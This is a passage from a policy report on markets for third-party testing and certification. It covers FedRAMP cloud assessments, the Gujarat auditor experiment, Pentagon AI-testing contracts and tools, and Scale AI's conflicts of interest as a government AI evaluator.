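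These waits come on top of the laboratory's own work. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* puts the whole process at 18 to 30 months and says it can easily cost more than $200,000. A large company can bear the delay and expense more easily than a small one, so a rule meant to create a market for testing can reduce competition in the market for the products. The delays became more serious in September 2026, when certificates under the older FIPS 140-2 were due to expire. Keyfactor, a security company, warned in *FIPS 140-3* that sellers without a new certificate would be shut out of new federal purchases.

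Amazon's module spent more than a year on NIST's list, nearly as long as the hardest part of FrontierMath stayed useful. If AI test results had to wait in a similar queue, the government would often be certifying models that their developers had already replaced. An agency that requires AI tests for its purchases therefore has to pay for enough reviewers before the rule takes effect, or let accredited laboratories issue results immediately and check a sample of them later. The second option would make the choice of laboratory matter more, because a lenient laboratory could clear a product for sale before any official had reviewed it.

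## FedRAMP and assessors paid by the companies they assess

Cloud companies that sell to the US government choose and pay the firms that assess their security, much as makers of security products choose and pay laboratories. The White House budget office (OMB) created the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) in 2011 so that agencies could share one assessment of each cloud service. OMB has required agencies to use FedRAMP for almost all cloud services since June 2014. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, runs the programme.

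### Who does what, and what it costs

FedRAMP sets security controls, such as encrypting data and asking users for more than a password. The controls are stricter for services whose failure would do more harm. A cloud company writes a plan explaining how it meets each control, then hires an accredited assessor to test the controls and report the results. An agency that wants the service reviews these documents and decides whether to accept the risk. FedRAMP's staff check the assessment before they list the service as authorised. Other agencies can then reuse the documents, though each still makes its own decision.

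The requirement created a substantial business for assessors. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) counted 300 authorised services in April 2023. The 24 main federal agencies held 1,478 authorisations to use them, or about five per service. Eight cloud companies estimated that authorisation had cost them between $300,000 and $3.7 million, averaging $1.55 million. Some estimates left out the companies' own staff costs, while others included the cost of rebuilding parts of their systems. One company's estimate of about $367,000 covered only its assessor's fees. At that price, the first assessments of 300 services would have earned assessors about $110 million, and FedRAMP also requires periodic reassessments.

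Demand would have been higher if every agency had followed the rule. In a survey for GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019), 15 of 24 agencies said they used services without FedRAMP authorisation, and one of them used 90. OMB had not effectively monitored compliance. Nine agencies still reported using such services in early fiscal year 2023. A firm that builds a test because of a purchase requirement therefore has to allow for agencies that ignore it.

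Schellman (2026) describes itself as the only firm to have assessed more than 200 cloud services, which is the clearest sign of how concentrated the business is. The programme had only 300 authorised services three years earlier, but Schellman's market share cannot be worked out from these figures, because the total has since grown and a service can change assessors. Small assessors can stay in the programme because the 2026 rules require them to complete only two assessments every two years, according to Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP Compliance 2026*. FedRAMP has decided not to collect or publish what assessors charge, so cloud companies will still find it hard to compare prices.

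### What agencies and companies told GAO

In the 2019 report, 22 of 23 agencies called the assessments beneficial, though only ten chose "very beneficial". Officials said the assessors' work made their own reviews quicker. Eleven agencies thought FedRAMP had made their data more secure, ten saw no change, and one thought its data were less secure because it had less control over them. These answers are weak evidence that the assessments were thorough, because an agency cannot report a flaw that neither it nor the assessor has noticed.

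The agencies' own testing also had gaps. Agencies remain responsible for some controls after moving to the cloud. GAO examined how four agencies had tested these controls on ten systems and found that they had fully summarised the results for only three of the systems. GSA, which runs FedRAMP, had left out the results for 17 controls on one of its own systems.

Three of the 13 cloud companies in GAO's 2024 review reported problems with assessors. Two said assessors interpreted the requirements inconsistently, and one of them said a different interpretation could significantly raise its costs. The third had trouble finding an assessor that suited its "priorities and budget". Companies would make these complaints in a market that rewarded lenient assessors, but they might also make them if the rules were unclear.

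### How Microsoft's GCC High won authorisation

Microsoft's Government Community Cloud High (GCC High) is a set of Office 365 services for sensitive government data. In March 2026 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of FedRAMP's review of GCC High, based on internal FedRAMP documents and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

The Justice Department approved Microsoft's GCC High in early 2020, after an assessor hired by the company had evaluated it. When the application reached FedRAMP that April, reviewers asked for diagrams showing where Microsoft encrypted and decrypted data as it moved between servers, and agreed to start with the email service alone. Members of the review team said Amazon and Google routinely supplied such diagrams, but Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that left out these details. Microsoft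 says that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams and that it shared the information in other ways.

Coalfire and Kratos, two assessors hired by Microsoft, privately told FedRAMP in 2020 that they could not get the information they needed for a proper assessment, according to a former reviewer. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to pass on criticisms that they would not put in their official reports. This gave officials warnings they might otherwise have missed, but other agencies would not see them in the official report. The practice also suggests that FedRAMP did not trust assessors to criticise a paying client openly.

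Kratos "absolutely refutes" that it would ever approve a product it could not fully vet, and says Microsoft submitted all the required diagrams. Coalfire did not answer ProPublica's questions. GSA says the payment arrangement creates no inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors who meet its expectations, and that assessors should report problems formally. FedRAMP had put Kratos under a corrective action plan because it thought the firm should press Microsoft harder. Kratos disagreed with the decision but gave some of its assessors more training.

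In October 2023, after 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP ended the process and told Microsoft it would have to start again. Microsoft objected, and the Justice Department took its side. A new FedRAMP director restarted the review in 2024 with a different team, which got through only two of the many services in GCC High. The team found problems with how Microsoft looked for and fixed vulnerabilities, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

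FedRAMP nevertheless authorised GCC High on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a warning to agencies about unknown risks. The team noted in its summary that a refusal would affect several agencies already using the product. Microsoft says it never received the team's criticisms, that its authorised products meet federal security requirements and that it has met the conditions. In 2025 it hired the Justice Department official who had approved GCC High, and it says the hiring had "absolutely no connection" with the authorisation.

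The reviewers complained that they could not tell whether GCC High was secure, so the case does not prove that it is insecure. It does show how lock-in can defeat a purchase requirement. Agencies could use GCC High while FedRAMP reviewed it, so by the time reviewers reached a conclusion, withdrawing the product would have been expensive and disruptive. A more independent assessor might have put its doubts in writing in 2020, when fewer agencies depended on the service. But even objections from FedRAMP's own reviewers, whom Microsoft did not pay, did not stop the authorisation. A government that requires AI tests should therefore insist on them before any agency uses the product.

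### FedRAMP 20x

FedRAMP began testing a redesign called 20x in April 2025. It replaces much of the written evidence with Key Security Indicators, which summarise what a secure cloud service should be able to do. FedRAMP's *RFC-0006 20x Phase One Key Security Indicators* calls for evidence that a computer can read, with automated checks wherever possible. For example, instead of describing its encryption policy, a company could run a program that checks every database and lists any with encryption turned off. In the second pilot, automated checks had to cover at least 70% of the indicators, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud business. An assessor still judges whether the company's approach is sound.

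The main attraction of 20x is speed. FedRAMP (2025) pointed out that the 26 services in its first pilot were more than its former authorisation board had processed in four years. This comparison overstates the speed of 20x, because the pilot covered only the lowest security level and FedRAMP finished reviewing just 13 of the 26, according to its own *20x Phase 1 Recap*. The second pilot, at the moderate level, is more impressive. It opened on 18 November 2025, and the first services received authorisation on 6 March 2026, according to FedRAMP (2026).

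In June 2026 FedRAMP issued rules that opened 20x to general use. The rules call FedRAMP's approval a "certification" to distinguish it from an agency's own decision to use a service (Davis Wright Tremaine, *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026*, 2026). Companies also no longer need an agency sponsor, according to Schellman. This should help small companies, some of which had struggled to find a willing agency.

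These changes do not assign assessors to companies or pay assessors from a common fund. FedRAMP's draft guidance also lets assessors advise companies on security if they "keep enough distance to challenge the provider's claims". The advice may be useful, but an assessor that later tests the result will partly be judging its own recommendations.

A company can run automated checks every day, while a written assessment gradually goes out of date, and a clear pass or fail leaves assessors less room for inconsistent interpretation. But, like SCAP scanners, automated checks find only the problems they were written to detect. A program can confirm that encryption is on for every connection in a company's list, but not that the list is complete, which is roughly what FedRAMP's reviewers wanted to know about GCC High.

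FedRAMP also has few people to examine the harder cases, with about two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, the lowest in a decade. People who have worked for it told ProPublica that it is now little more than a rubber stamp. GSA replied that the programme has stronger oversight than before, and that its role is to give agencies enough information, not to decide whether a service is secure enough. Many agencies lack the staff to make that decision well. GAO has made 12 recommendations to the State Department, Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration to fully carry out key cloud security practices.

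FedRAMP gave AI services priority in its second pilot. The resulting certificate covers the security of the service, not whether the model's answers are correct, so an agency should not mistake it for an AI evaluation.

### The Gujarat experiment

An experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat can show how assessors would behave if their clients did not hire them, which GAO's surveys and the Microsoft case cannot. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports on two years of work with the state's pollution regulator.

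Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential had been required to hire an auditor every year to measure their air and water pollution. The regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. These safeguards did not work well. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

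The experiment covered 473 factories and moved about half of them to a new system. The researchers assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee stayed the same:

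½ × 52,500 + ¼ × 40,000 + ¼ × 35,000 = 45,000.

Auditors in the old system tended to report pollution just below the legal limit. The table gives the share of airborne particle readings that fell between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| Source of the reading | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
| Independent checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles, but the independent checks found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory within the limit. The new system reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from choosing better auditors.

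Six months after the last audits, the factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The reduction came mainly from water pollution at the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues explain this by noting that the regulator usually reserves its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for factories far above the limit. The size of the effect is uncertain, because it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

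Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they did not randomise its timing. They argue that the parts depend on one another, because an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings if nobody repeated the measurements, and a reputation for leniency would still attract clients without random assignment. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300, mostly from lower pollution.

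### Using the Gujarat method for AI

The experiment supports the common fund that Koivula and Tlaie propose for AI evaluation, as long as someone also checks the evaluators' work. A second team can repeat an AI test if it has the same model version, harness and settings, so the government would have to require developers to keep the tested version available. If a repeat costs as much as the original test, repeating one test in five adds 20% to the total cost.

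Repeat tests are most useful where the right answer is clear, such as whether welfare software applies the rules correctly. Two honest evaluators may disagree about whether a model gives dangerous help with a cyberattack, so a bonus for matching the second team's judgement could teach evaluators to guess what that team will think.

Random assignment needs enough competent evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. A government could probably assemble a similar pool for ordinary office software, but few people specialise in testing the most capable AI models. Evaluators also need time to learn a complicated system. For such cases, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year. The fee would have to vary with the type of system, since a flat rate could be too high for testing a help desk and too low for a thorough test of an advanced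 model.

Central payment would also leave evaluators dependent on the developer for information. Gujarat's auditors could sample a factory's waste water themselves, whereas FedRAMP's assessors reportedly could not learn from Microsoft how its data moved. Central payment would have given the assessors less reason to keep quiet about this, but they would still have lacked the information. Central payment would not prevent deception either. US prosecutors allege that a former employee of the consulting firm Accenture hid a cloud product's deficiencies from its assessors. The former employee has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors have not charged Accenture.

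Evaluators therefore need a right of access, and the government has to be willing to stop buying from a company that refuses to grant it. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator had cut off utilities to about a tenth of the factories, so the factories had reason to take a bad report seriously. An AI developer has much less reason to take one seriously if agencies will keep using its product whatever the evaluator finds.

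## The Pentagon's contracts for AI testing tools

The US Defense Department tried to build a supply of AI tests without requiring anyone to buy them. Cloud companies, by contrast, hire FedRAMP assessors because they need authorisation to sell to most federal agencies. In 2022 the department approved 79 suppliers under an agreement that let any federal agency order AI testing from them, but a contract tracker lists no spending under it. The department has also paid firms to develop free testing software through the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), which has produced working tools, mostly for AI that analyses images.

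The Pentagon's AI office is responsible for both efforts. It began in 2018 as the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) replaced in 2022. By November 2026 the Pentagon had renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office.

### Room for 79 suppliers

JAIC invited bids in February 2021. It planned to sign 15 to 25 blanket purchase agreements with a combined ceiling of $249.5 million over five years (Edwards, 2021). Jane Pinelis, JAIC's testing chief, wanted to help new technology cross the "valley of death" between development and military use. She said in Nextgov's *JAIC Seeks Test and Evaluation Services for Artificial Intelligence* that vendors and users needed a connection, and "that connection is funding and that connection is a contract vehicle". The agreements provided a contract vehicle but no funding.

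In January 2022, about six months later than planned, the Army's contracting office signed agreements on JAIC's behalf with 79 suppliers, 44 of them small businesses and 35 large by JAIC's count. The agreements covered almost anything related to testing, from datasets and test harnesses to trials with users, according to C4ISRNET's *Pentagon's AI center awards contracts to 79 companies*.

A long list of suppliers gives buyers more choice and makes lock-in less likely, but it leaves less business for each firm. If agencies had spent the whole ceiling and divided it equally, each of the 79 suppliers would have received about $3.2 million over five years. With 15 to 25 suppliers, each would have received $10 million to $16.6 million. If a fifth of the $3.2 million were margin, the margin a firm expects on government orders (G) would be about $0.6 million, compared with the $6 million it cost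 to build and update the hypothetical welfare test. Some suppliers would have won far more than an equal share, but none could know in advance that it would be one of them.

### How an office orders a test

CDAO's *Test and Evaluation Services Blanket Purchase Agreement Ordering Guide* (2022) sets out how to order testing under the agreement. Suppose an Army programme office, which manages the development and purchase of a system, wants to test software that finds vehicles in drone images. It first writes a description of the work and the results it expects. It also researches the market, estimates the cost, states which security clearances the supplier needs and provides the money. CDAO then takes four or five working days to check that the work fits the agreement.

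For any order above $3,500, a contracting officer must send the request to all 79 suppliers. The guide recommends giving them ten days to reply. Suppliers that don't want to bid must give a brief reason, such as a conflict of interest. The programme office compares the proposals on price and other criteria it has announced in advance, such as technical approach and past performance. It can then sign an order worth up to $15 million.

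This is quicker than starting a new procurement, and the AI office charges no fee. But the programme office still has to do most of the work of buying, and it could receive dozens of proposals for a small test. It can skip the competition if the need is urgent, if only one supplier can do the work, or if the order logically follows an earlier one that all suppliers could bid for. The exception for follow-on orders would save time, but it could lock an office into its first tester.

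The procedure gives the tester some independence because the government chooses and pays it, whereas under FedRAMP the cloud company does both. However, the programme office may want its system to pass almost as much as the developer does, since a bad result could delay the programme.

### The spending record

In November 2025, almost four years after the awards, HigherGov's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) Test And Evaluation (T&E) BPA* listed $0 in obligations, meaning legal commitments to pay. HigherGov is a commercial service that tracks federal contracts. In June 2026, its *W52P1J22A0073 Blanket Purchase Agreement*, the entry for the agreement with the data company Scale AI, still showed that 0% of the whole $249 million ceiling had been used. Agencies can place orders until late January 2027.

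These entries do not prove that nobody placed an order. Public contract records leave out classified work, and a contracting officer may have recorded an order under the wrong agreement. HigherGov's data also contain at least one oddity, because the entry for the whole agreement lists a $15 million ceiling, which is the limit on a single order.

Even so, these gaps are unlikely to hide heavy use. Suppliers began announcing their places on the agreement in January 2022 and would have had even more reason to announce a paid order, but none seems to have done so. Confirming that there were no orders would require government records, either from the spending database USAspending or from the AI office. Buyers must send the AI office a report on each order, including its value and how many suppliers chose not to bid. If the office published these reports, other governments could learn whether buyers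 never asked for tests or suppliers declined to offer them.

### Why programme offices had little reason to buy

Programme offices had plenty of systems to test. The Pentagon had 378 uses of AI in February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a report on responsible military use of AI published that October. But an office that orders an independent test has to pay for it from its own budget. The office may have to delay its system and ask for more money if the test finds a serious fault, and if the test finds nothing, it has spent money it could have used to improve the system. Much of the benefit of finding a fault goes to the soldiers who would have used the software and to other offices considering buying it.

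In February 2024 the AI office (CDAO) presented a survey of military programmes in its slides *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*. The survey found "widespread interest" in testing infrastructure for the whole department, although programmes were already paying for some testing of their own. This suggests that they valued testing but wanted someone else to provide the shared part of it. A supplier that took their interest as a sign of future orders would have overestimated government demand.

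Many offices also lacked the expertise to order a good test. The slides list military AI testers' lack of experience and specialist knowledge as a key problem. They also say that "your starting metrics will not be the correct metrics for the system". This makes it hard to write a detailed order in advance, yet the ordering guide states a preference for fixed-price contracts with measurable results. An office could pay by the hour instead, but had to justify it.

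A rule could have made offices order tests despite these obstacles, but Pentagon policy leaves it to each military service and agency to carry out the department's principles for responsible AI. CDAO's *Pathway to AI Readiness* offers questions for offices to ask themselves, such as whether they have chosen relevant performance measures. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* criticises the department for lacking standard, enforceable AI safety benchmarks. GAO has recommended that Pentagon policy require programmes to involve testers when planning how to buy a system.

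For its October 2026 report, GAO asked ten parts of the department about one AI system each. Four said that none of their system's requirements matched the department's principles for responsible AI, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs. Ten selected cases cannot show how common these gaps are among 378 cases, but an office whose requirements don't reflect the principles has little reason to pay for tests of whether a system meets them.

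### JATIC's free testing tools

Through JATIC, the AI office pays for development directly, so suppliers do not have to wait for programme offices to place orders. The 2024 slides list 11 tools from seven developers, and five of them already existed as open-source software. The table shows the main tools.

| Tool | Developer | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | IBM | Attacks a model with deliberately altered inputs and tries out defences |
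| Armory | Two Six Tech | Runs large numbers of such attacks |
| Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) | Kitware | Alters images to imitate realistic operating conditions |
| Explainable AI Toolkit (XAITK) | Kitware | Highlights the parts of an image that influenced a prediction |
| Dataset analysis library | ARiA | Measures how datasets differ and change |
| jatic toolbox | MIT | Provides common formats so that the tools work together |
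| RealLabel | MORSE Corp | Finds likely errors in the labels of test data |
| Gradient | MORSE Corp | Produces standard test reports |

An Army office testing a drone's vehicle detector could combine several of these tools. Suppose the detector finds 90 of 100 vehicles in clear images. NRTK would alter the images to imitate the effects of a particular camera or sensor. The office would then run the detector on them through MAITE, JATIC's library of common formats, as NRTK's *JATIC Interoperability* explains. If the detector now found only 60 vehicles, XAITK could show whether it relied on the vehicles or on the road around them. DataEval, another JATIC tool, could check whether the training images differed from those the drone would take in use.

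The office would still have to decide whether 60 out of 100 was good enough. It would also need someone to run the tools, and JATIC has tried to make them easier to run. *Integrating AI into Government Agencies*, by the technology firm MetroStar, describes the firm's work on a platform that stores models, runs tests and generates reports. The software firm OpenTeams maintains a program that brings the tools together for analysts, and the firm's *Checkmaite* describes it as originally an integration point for every JATIC tool.

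The programme office or the developer can run free tools and choose which results to report, so free tools do not make a test independent. Some toolmakers also work on the kind of AI that their tools test. Kitware, for example, builds systems that recognise objects in images. Outsiders can check the open code to see whether a tool favours certain models, which offers some protection if someone takes the time to do it.

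### Users, money and missing language models

CDAO's *Analytic Tools* lists military programmes, research laboratories, companies and universities as JATIC's intended users but gives no usage figures. In early 2024 only people with a military, government or federally funded research email address could get the current tools through JATIC's own site. Several tools are now available to everyone. Without usage figures, it is impossible to say whether JATIC has led programme offices to test more or has mainly given existing testers better software.

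The size of JATIC's budget is also unclear. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), which lists the Pentagon's research and testing budgets, has no separate line for it. In November 2024, Kitware (2024) announced a $2.2 million second-phase contract. The contract lasted one year and paid for further development and maintenance of XAITK and NRTK, according to Kitware's *CDAO JATIC*.

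JATIC's main limitation is its focus on images. The AI office decided to begin with two tasks, classifying images and detecting objects in them. JATIC's *MAITE* describes the common library as software for testing supervised machine-learning models, which learn from examples with known answers. The library suits a vehicle detector, because testers can compare its output with the vehicles' true positions, but it does not provide a way to judge a language model's advice or an agent that takes dozens of steps to complete a task.

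The AI office has supported other work on language models. In a pilot with the non-profit Humane Intelligence, more than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts compared three models for use in military medicine, according to Fox's *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets*. Kitware's *AI Test, Evaluation, and Assurance* also describes MAGNET, a toolkit for evaluating generative AI that the company was still developing. The 2024 slides don't include either project among the JATIC tools.

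### Possible orders and paid development

The 2022 agreement and JATIC affect different parts of a firm's decision to build a tool. The agreement could raise G by making orders easier to place. An order could also have raised S, the public share of development costs, by paying for new tools. Both effects depended on a programme office deciding to buy.

JATIC raised S from the start. Kitware's one-year contract was worth less than 1% of the agreement's ceiling, but Kitware could use it to pay engineers. Kitware also had a low F, the cost of building and updating a tool, because its two toolkits built on earlier research for the Pentagon's advanced research agency (DARPA) and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. JATIC obtained tools from firms like Kitware, but this does not prove that a similar contract would persuade a new firm to enter the market.

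JATIC has not created a viable market either. Its tools are free, so P, the margin from other customers, has to come from related services. Kitware can probably survive without JATIC, because it sells support and training for its open-source software and has other research customers. The tools might not do as well, because if the Pentagon stopped paying for maintenance, they would depend on volunteers or on users willing to contribute, as the file checker veraPDF does.

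The Pentagon could have combined the two approaches by having JATIC supply the common software and using a central budget to pay firms on the 2022 agreement to test programmes' systems with it. Programme offices would then have had less reason to avoid testing, and suppliers would have had paid work that did not depend on selling software. The government could also have promised each supplier a minimum order, which would have been much cheaper with a shorter list of suppliers. At $500,000 each, the orders would have cost $39.5 million for 79 suppliers but $7.5 million for 15.

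### Cuts to the testing offices since 2025

The Pentagon also has an office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), that is supposed to examine weapons programmes from outside. It oversees tests of whether weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff of 94 to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Hegseth said a review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons.

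GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that DOT&E had 89 authorised civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. The number of programmes DOT&E oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but staff said they now had more programmes to cover, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought this made soldiers more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults.

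Staff also worried that the military services might use a faster purchasing route, the middle tier of acquisition, to avoid some tests. This route is outside DOT&E's formal mandate, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Congress told DOT&E to report on how the reorganisation affected testing, but DOT&E missed the deadline and still had not reported by May 2026.

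Its budget may shrink further. For fiscal year 2027, the Department of War requested $112.4 million for the operational testing account, down from $336.1 million in 2026. Part of the cut may be a transfer, since the request also includes $9 million for live-fire testing in another account and raises a central testing investment fund from $808 million to $1.15 billion. But money for test ranges and equipment does not replace officials who can insist that a programme use them.

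In August 2025 the Pentagon also moved its AI office, which had reported directly to the deputy defence secretary, under the department's research and engineering chief. CDAO (2025) said this would speed up the use of AI. The office also closed its technology directorate, which had received more than $340 million in fiscal year 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon's AI office eliminates CTO directorate in pursuit of 'efficiencies'*. An official said the closure had little effect because every other directorate had its own technical staff. But the office had also lost many senior leaders and technical employees. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that by February 2026 the office had filled only three of the ten positions for overseeing responsible AI.

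Since the office was last renamed, its website has listed only its two most senior officials, so a testing firm may not know who would approve its next contract. The office says that existing programmes and requests for bids will continue, according to Vincent (2026) in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*.

### A request for a common harness

In March 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for a harness that could test any AI system. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an 'evaluation harness'* (2026) describes the project, MYSTIC DEPOT. The harness had to work on classified networks, attack models with hostile prompts, and compare the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. The agencies also wanted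 benchmarks for government tasks and a plan to maintain them and keep AI vendors from gaming them.

MYSTIC DEPOT would cover the language models that JATIC's image tools leave out. The agencies also said they intended to use the harness in several programmes, which gives suppliers more reason to expect orders than the 2022 agreement did. It is unclear whether they have awarded a contract. If they choose one supplier, they will need the right to move their benchmarks and past results to another firm's software to avoid lock-in.

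The agencies would also have to decide who pays each time a programme office uses the harness. If the office pays from its own budget and no rule requires a test, it will have the same reasons not to order one as it had under the 2022 agreement.

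## Scale AI and the independence of an evaluation supplier

Scale AI was one of the 79 suppliers that the Pentagon approved for AI testing in 2022. The San Francisco company began in 2016 by labelling the text and images that developers use to train AI models. It has since written tests for the Pentagon and for CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, while also selling data and software. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of the company, which gave an AI developer a large stake in a tester that the government had chosen from outside that group.

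### A testing framework for the Pentagon

The 2022 agreement had a ceiling of nearly $250 million for all 79 suppliers combined. Demarest (2024) described Scale's place on it as a contract worth that amount, but HigherGov lists no orders placed with Scale.

In February 2024 the Pentagon's AI office gave Scale a one-year contract, at an undisclosed price, to build a testing framework for language models. Under the plan described in DefenseScoop's *Scale AI to set the Pentagon's path for testing*, military staff would help write prompts with good answers, and reviewers would check these in several rounds. Scale would hold the examples back from training, test existing models on them and summarise each model's strengths and weaknesses in a short document called a model card. Eventually, models in use were supposed to alert officials when they strayed outside the subjects covered in testing.

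Scale AI's evaluation work for the Pentagon filled a gap left by the Pentagon's image-testing tools, and military staff could judge answers that Scale's staff could not. But the method was largely Scale's. The company's press release (Business Wire, 2024) said the Pentagon was adopting a methodology that Scale had published the previous summer. Relying on a supplier's method creates a risk of vendor capture, though there is no public evidence that Scale favoured its own products.

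### The research agreement with CAISI

Scale signed a research agreement with CAISI in February 2025 and became the first outside firm authorised to assess models on the centre's behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. The two would jointly write tests in areas such as mathematics, reasoning and coding. Developers could choose to have Scale run the tests on their models, then decide whether to share the results with CAISI and similar institutes abroad.

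Scale AI argued that this would open testing to developers of any size and save governments the cost of building their own operation. The first point has some merit, since CAISI's voluntary testing had until then involved only large companies. But if ten developers took a test and the four that failed didn't report their results, CAISI would see only the six passes. FedRAMP also lets companies choose their assessor, but it requires them to submit the assessor's report.

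The law behind such agreements lets a government laboratory contribute staff and equipment but not pay its partner. Scale therefore had to cover its share of the work from other income. A large data company can afford this, and may expect influence or later contracts in return. A small firm that only writes tests would find its share much harder to fund.

### Meta's investment and Scale's safeguards

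Meta paid $14.3 billion for its 49% stake, which valued Scale at more than $29 billion, according to Fortune (2025). It also hired Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, who became Meta's chief AI officer and kept a seat on Scale's board. Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026) describes Wang as Scale's chairman.

Days after the deal, OpenAI confirmed that it was phasing out its work with Scale. *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) reports that OpenAI had started to leave before the deal because it needed more specialised data, so Meta's investment can't be the whole reason. Google reportedly planned to leave too. The break may not have been complete, because *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) still names OpenAI and Google among the companies whose models Scale's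 data team helps improve.

The deal raised concerns that Meta could learn about its rivals' work through Scale. Scale replied that it would give Meta no access to its internal systems or to other customers' confidential information. *What Meta's Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors* (Lennon and Levinson, 2025) adds that Scale keeps each customer's data separate and that outside firms test its security. Wang would take no part in daily management, and directors would withdraw from decisions where they had a conflict of interest. Jason Droege, then interim chief executive, said Meta had no "preferential access", according to Bloomberg's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup's Independence After Meta Deal* (2025).

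These are sensible protections against leaks, but a tester can favour its owner without leaking anything. Scale could choose subjects in which Meta's models do well, or look less hard for their faults. Washington Technology's *DOD grows Scale AI agreement to $500M* (2026) notes that Meta's shares in Scale carry no votes. This limits Meta's formal control, but Meta still has a financial interest, and Scale's staff know about it. Scale is therefore not an independent evaluator of Meta's models. Its tests of other companies' models also need care, because Meta benefits when its rivals do badly.

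### What the $500 million agreement buys

In September 2025 the Pentagon's AI office signed a five-year agreement with Scale worth up to $100 million. It followed two and a half years of prototype agreements (Harris, *From Prototype to Production*, 2025). The office committed $40.7 million to the first project, which was to prepare data for AI (Axios, *Scale AI strikes deal with Pentagon*, 2025). In May 2026 it raised the agreement's ceiling to $500 million.

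Harris (2026), in *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million*, lists what military offices can order:

- the Data Engine, which labels images and other data and helps offices build and test vision models
- the GenAI Platform, on which staff can adapt, test and run language models on classified networks
- Donovan, which searches large amounts of text and supports decisions
- short engineering projects for particular missions.

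Two of the products include testing. Scale does not say how much of the $500 million pays for it, so the total is a poor guide to the Pentagon's demand for AI tests.

The terms are much easier for buyers than those of the 2022 agreement. An office can order from Scale at agreed prices without a competition, and the AI office pays part of the cost. These terms probably increased demand, but the products probably did too, since an office that orders Donovan gets software its staff can use. A future agreement for independent testing could include the same cost sharing without giving all the work to one firm.

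Buying everything from Scale also increases the risk of lock-in. An office that keeps its data, models and test results on Scale's platform would have to move all three to change suppliers.

### Selling data, applications and tests together

Scale pays experts to write examples that AI models learn from. If it also writes the tests, it knows which examples would raise a model's score. It could sell a developer training data that closely resembles the test, and the model would then look more capable or safer than it is. This could happen by accident if the same chemist wrote questions for both the training data and the test.

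Scale could also lose a data customer over a bad test result. In September 2025 Droege said each of Scale's main lines of business was worth several hundred million dollars, according to Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025). A testing contract would have to be very large to matter as much.

Scale's applications create a different conflict. The company wrote the Pentagon's testing framework for language models, and now sells the Pentagon software that uses such models. If the AI office used that framework to compare Donovan with a rival product, Scale would have helped set the criteria for judging its own product. Dina (2026) reported in July, in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, that Scale expects its applications business to overtake its data business within 18 months, so the problem is likely to grow.

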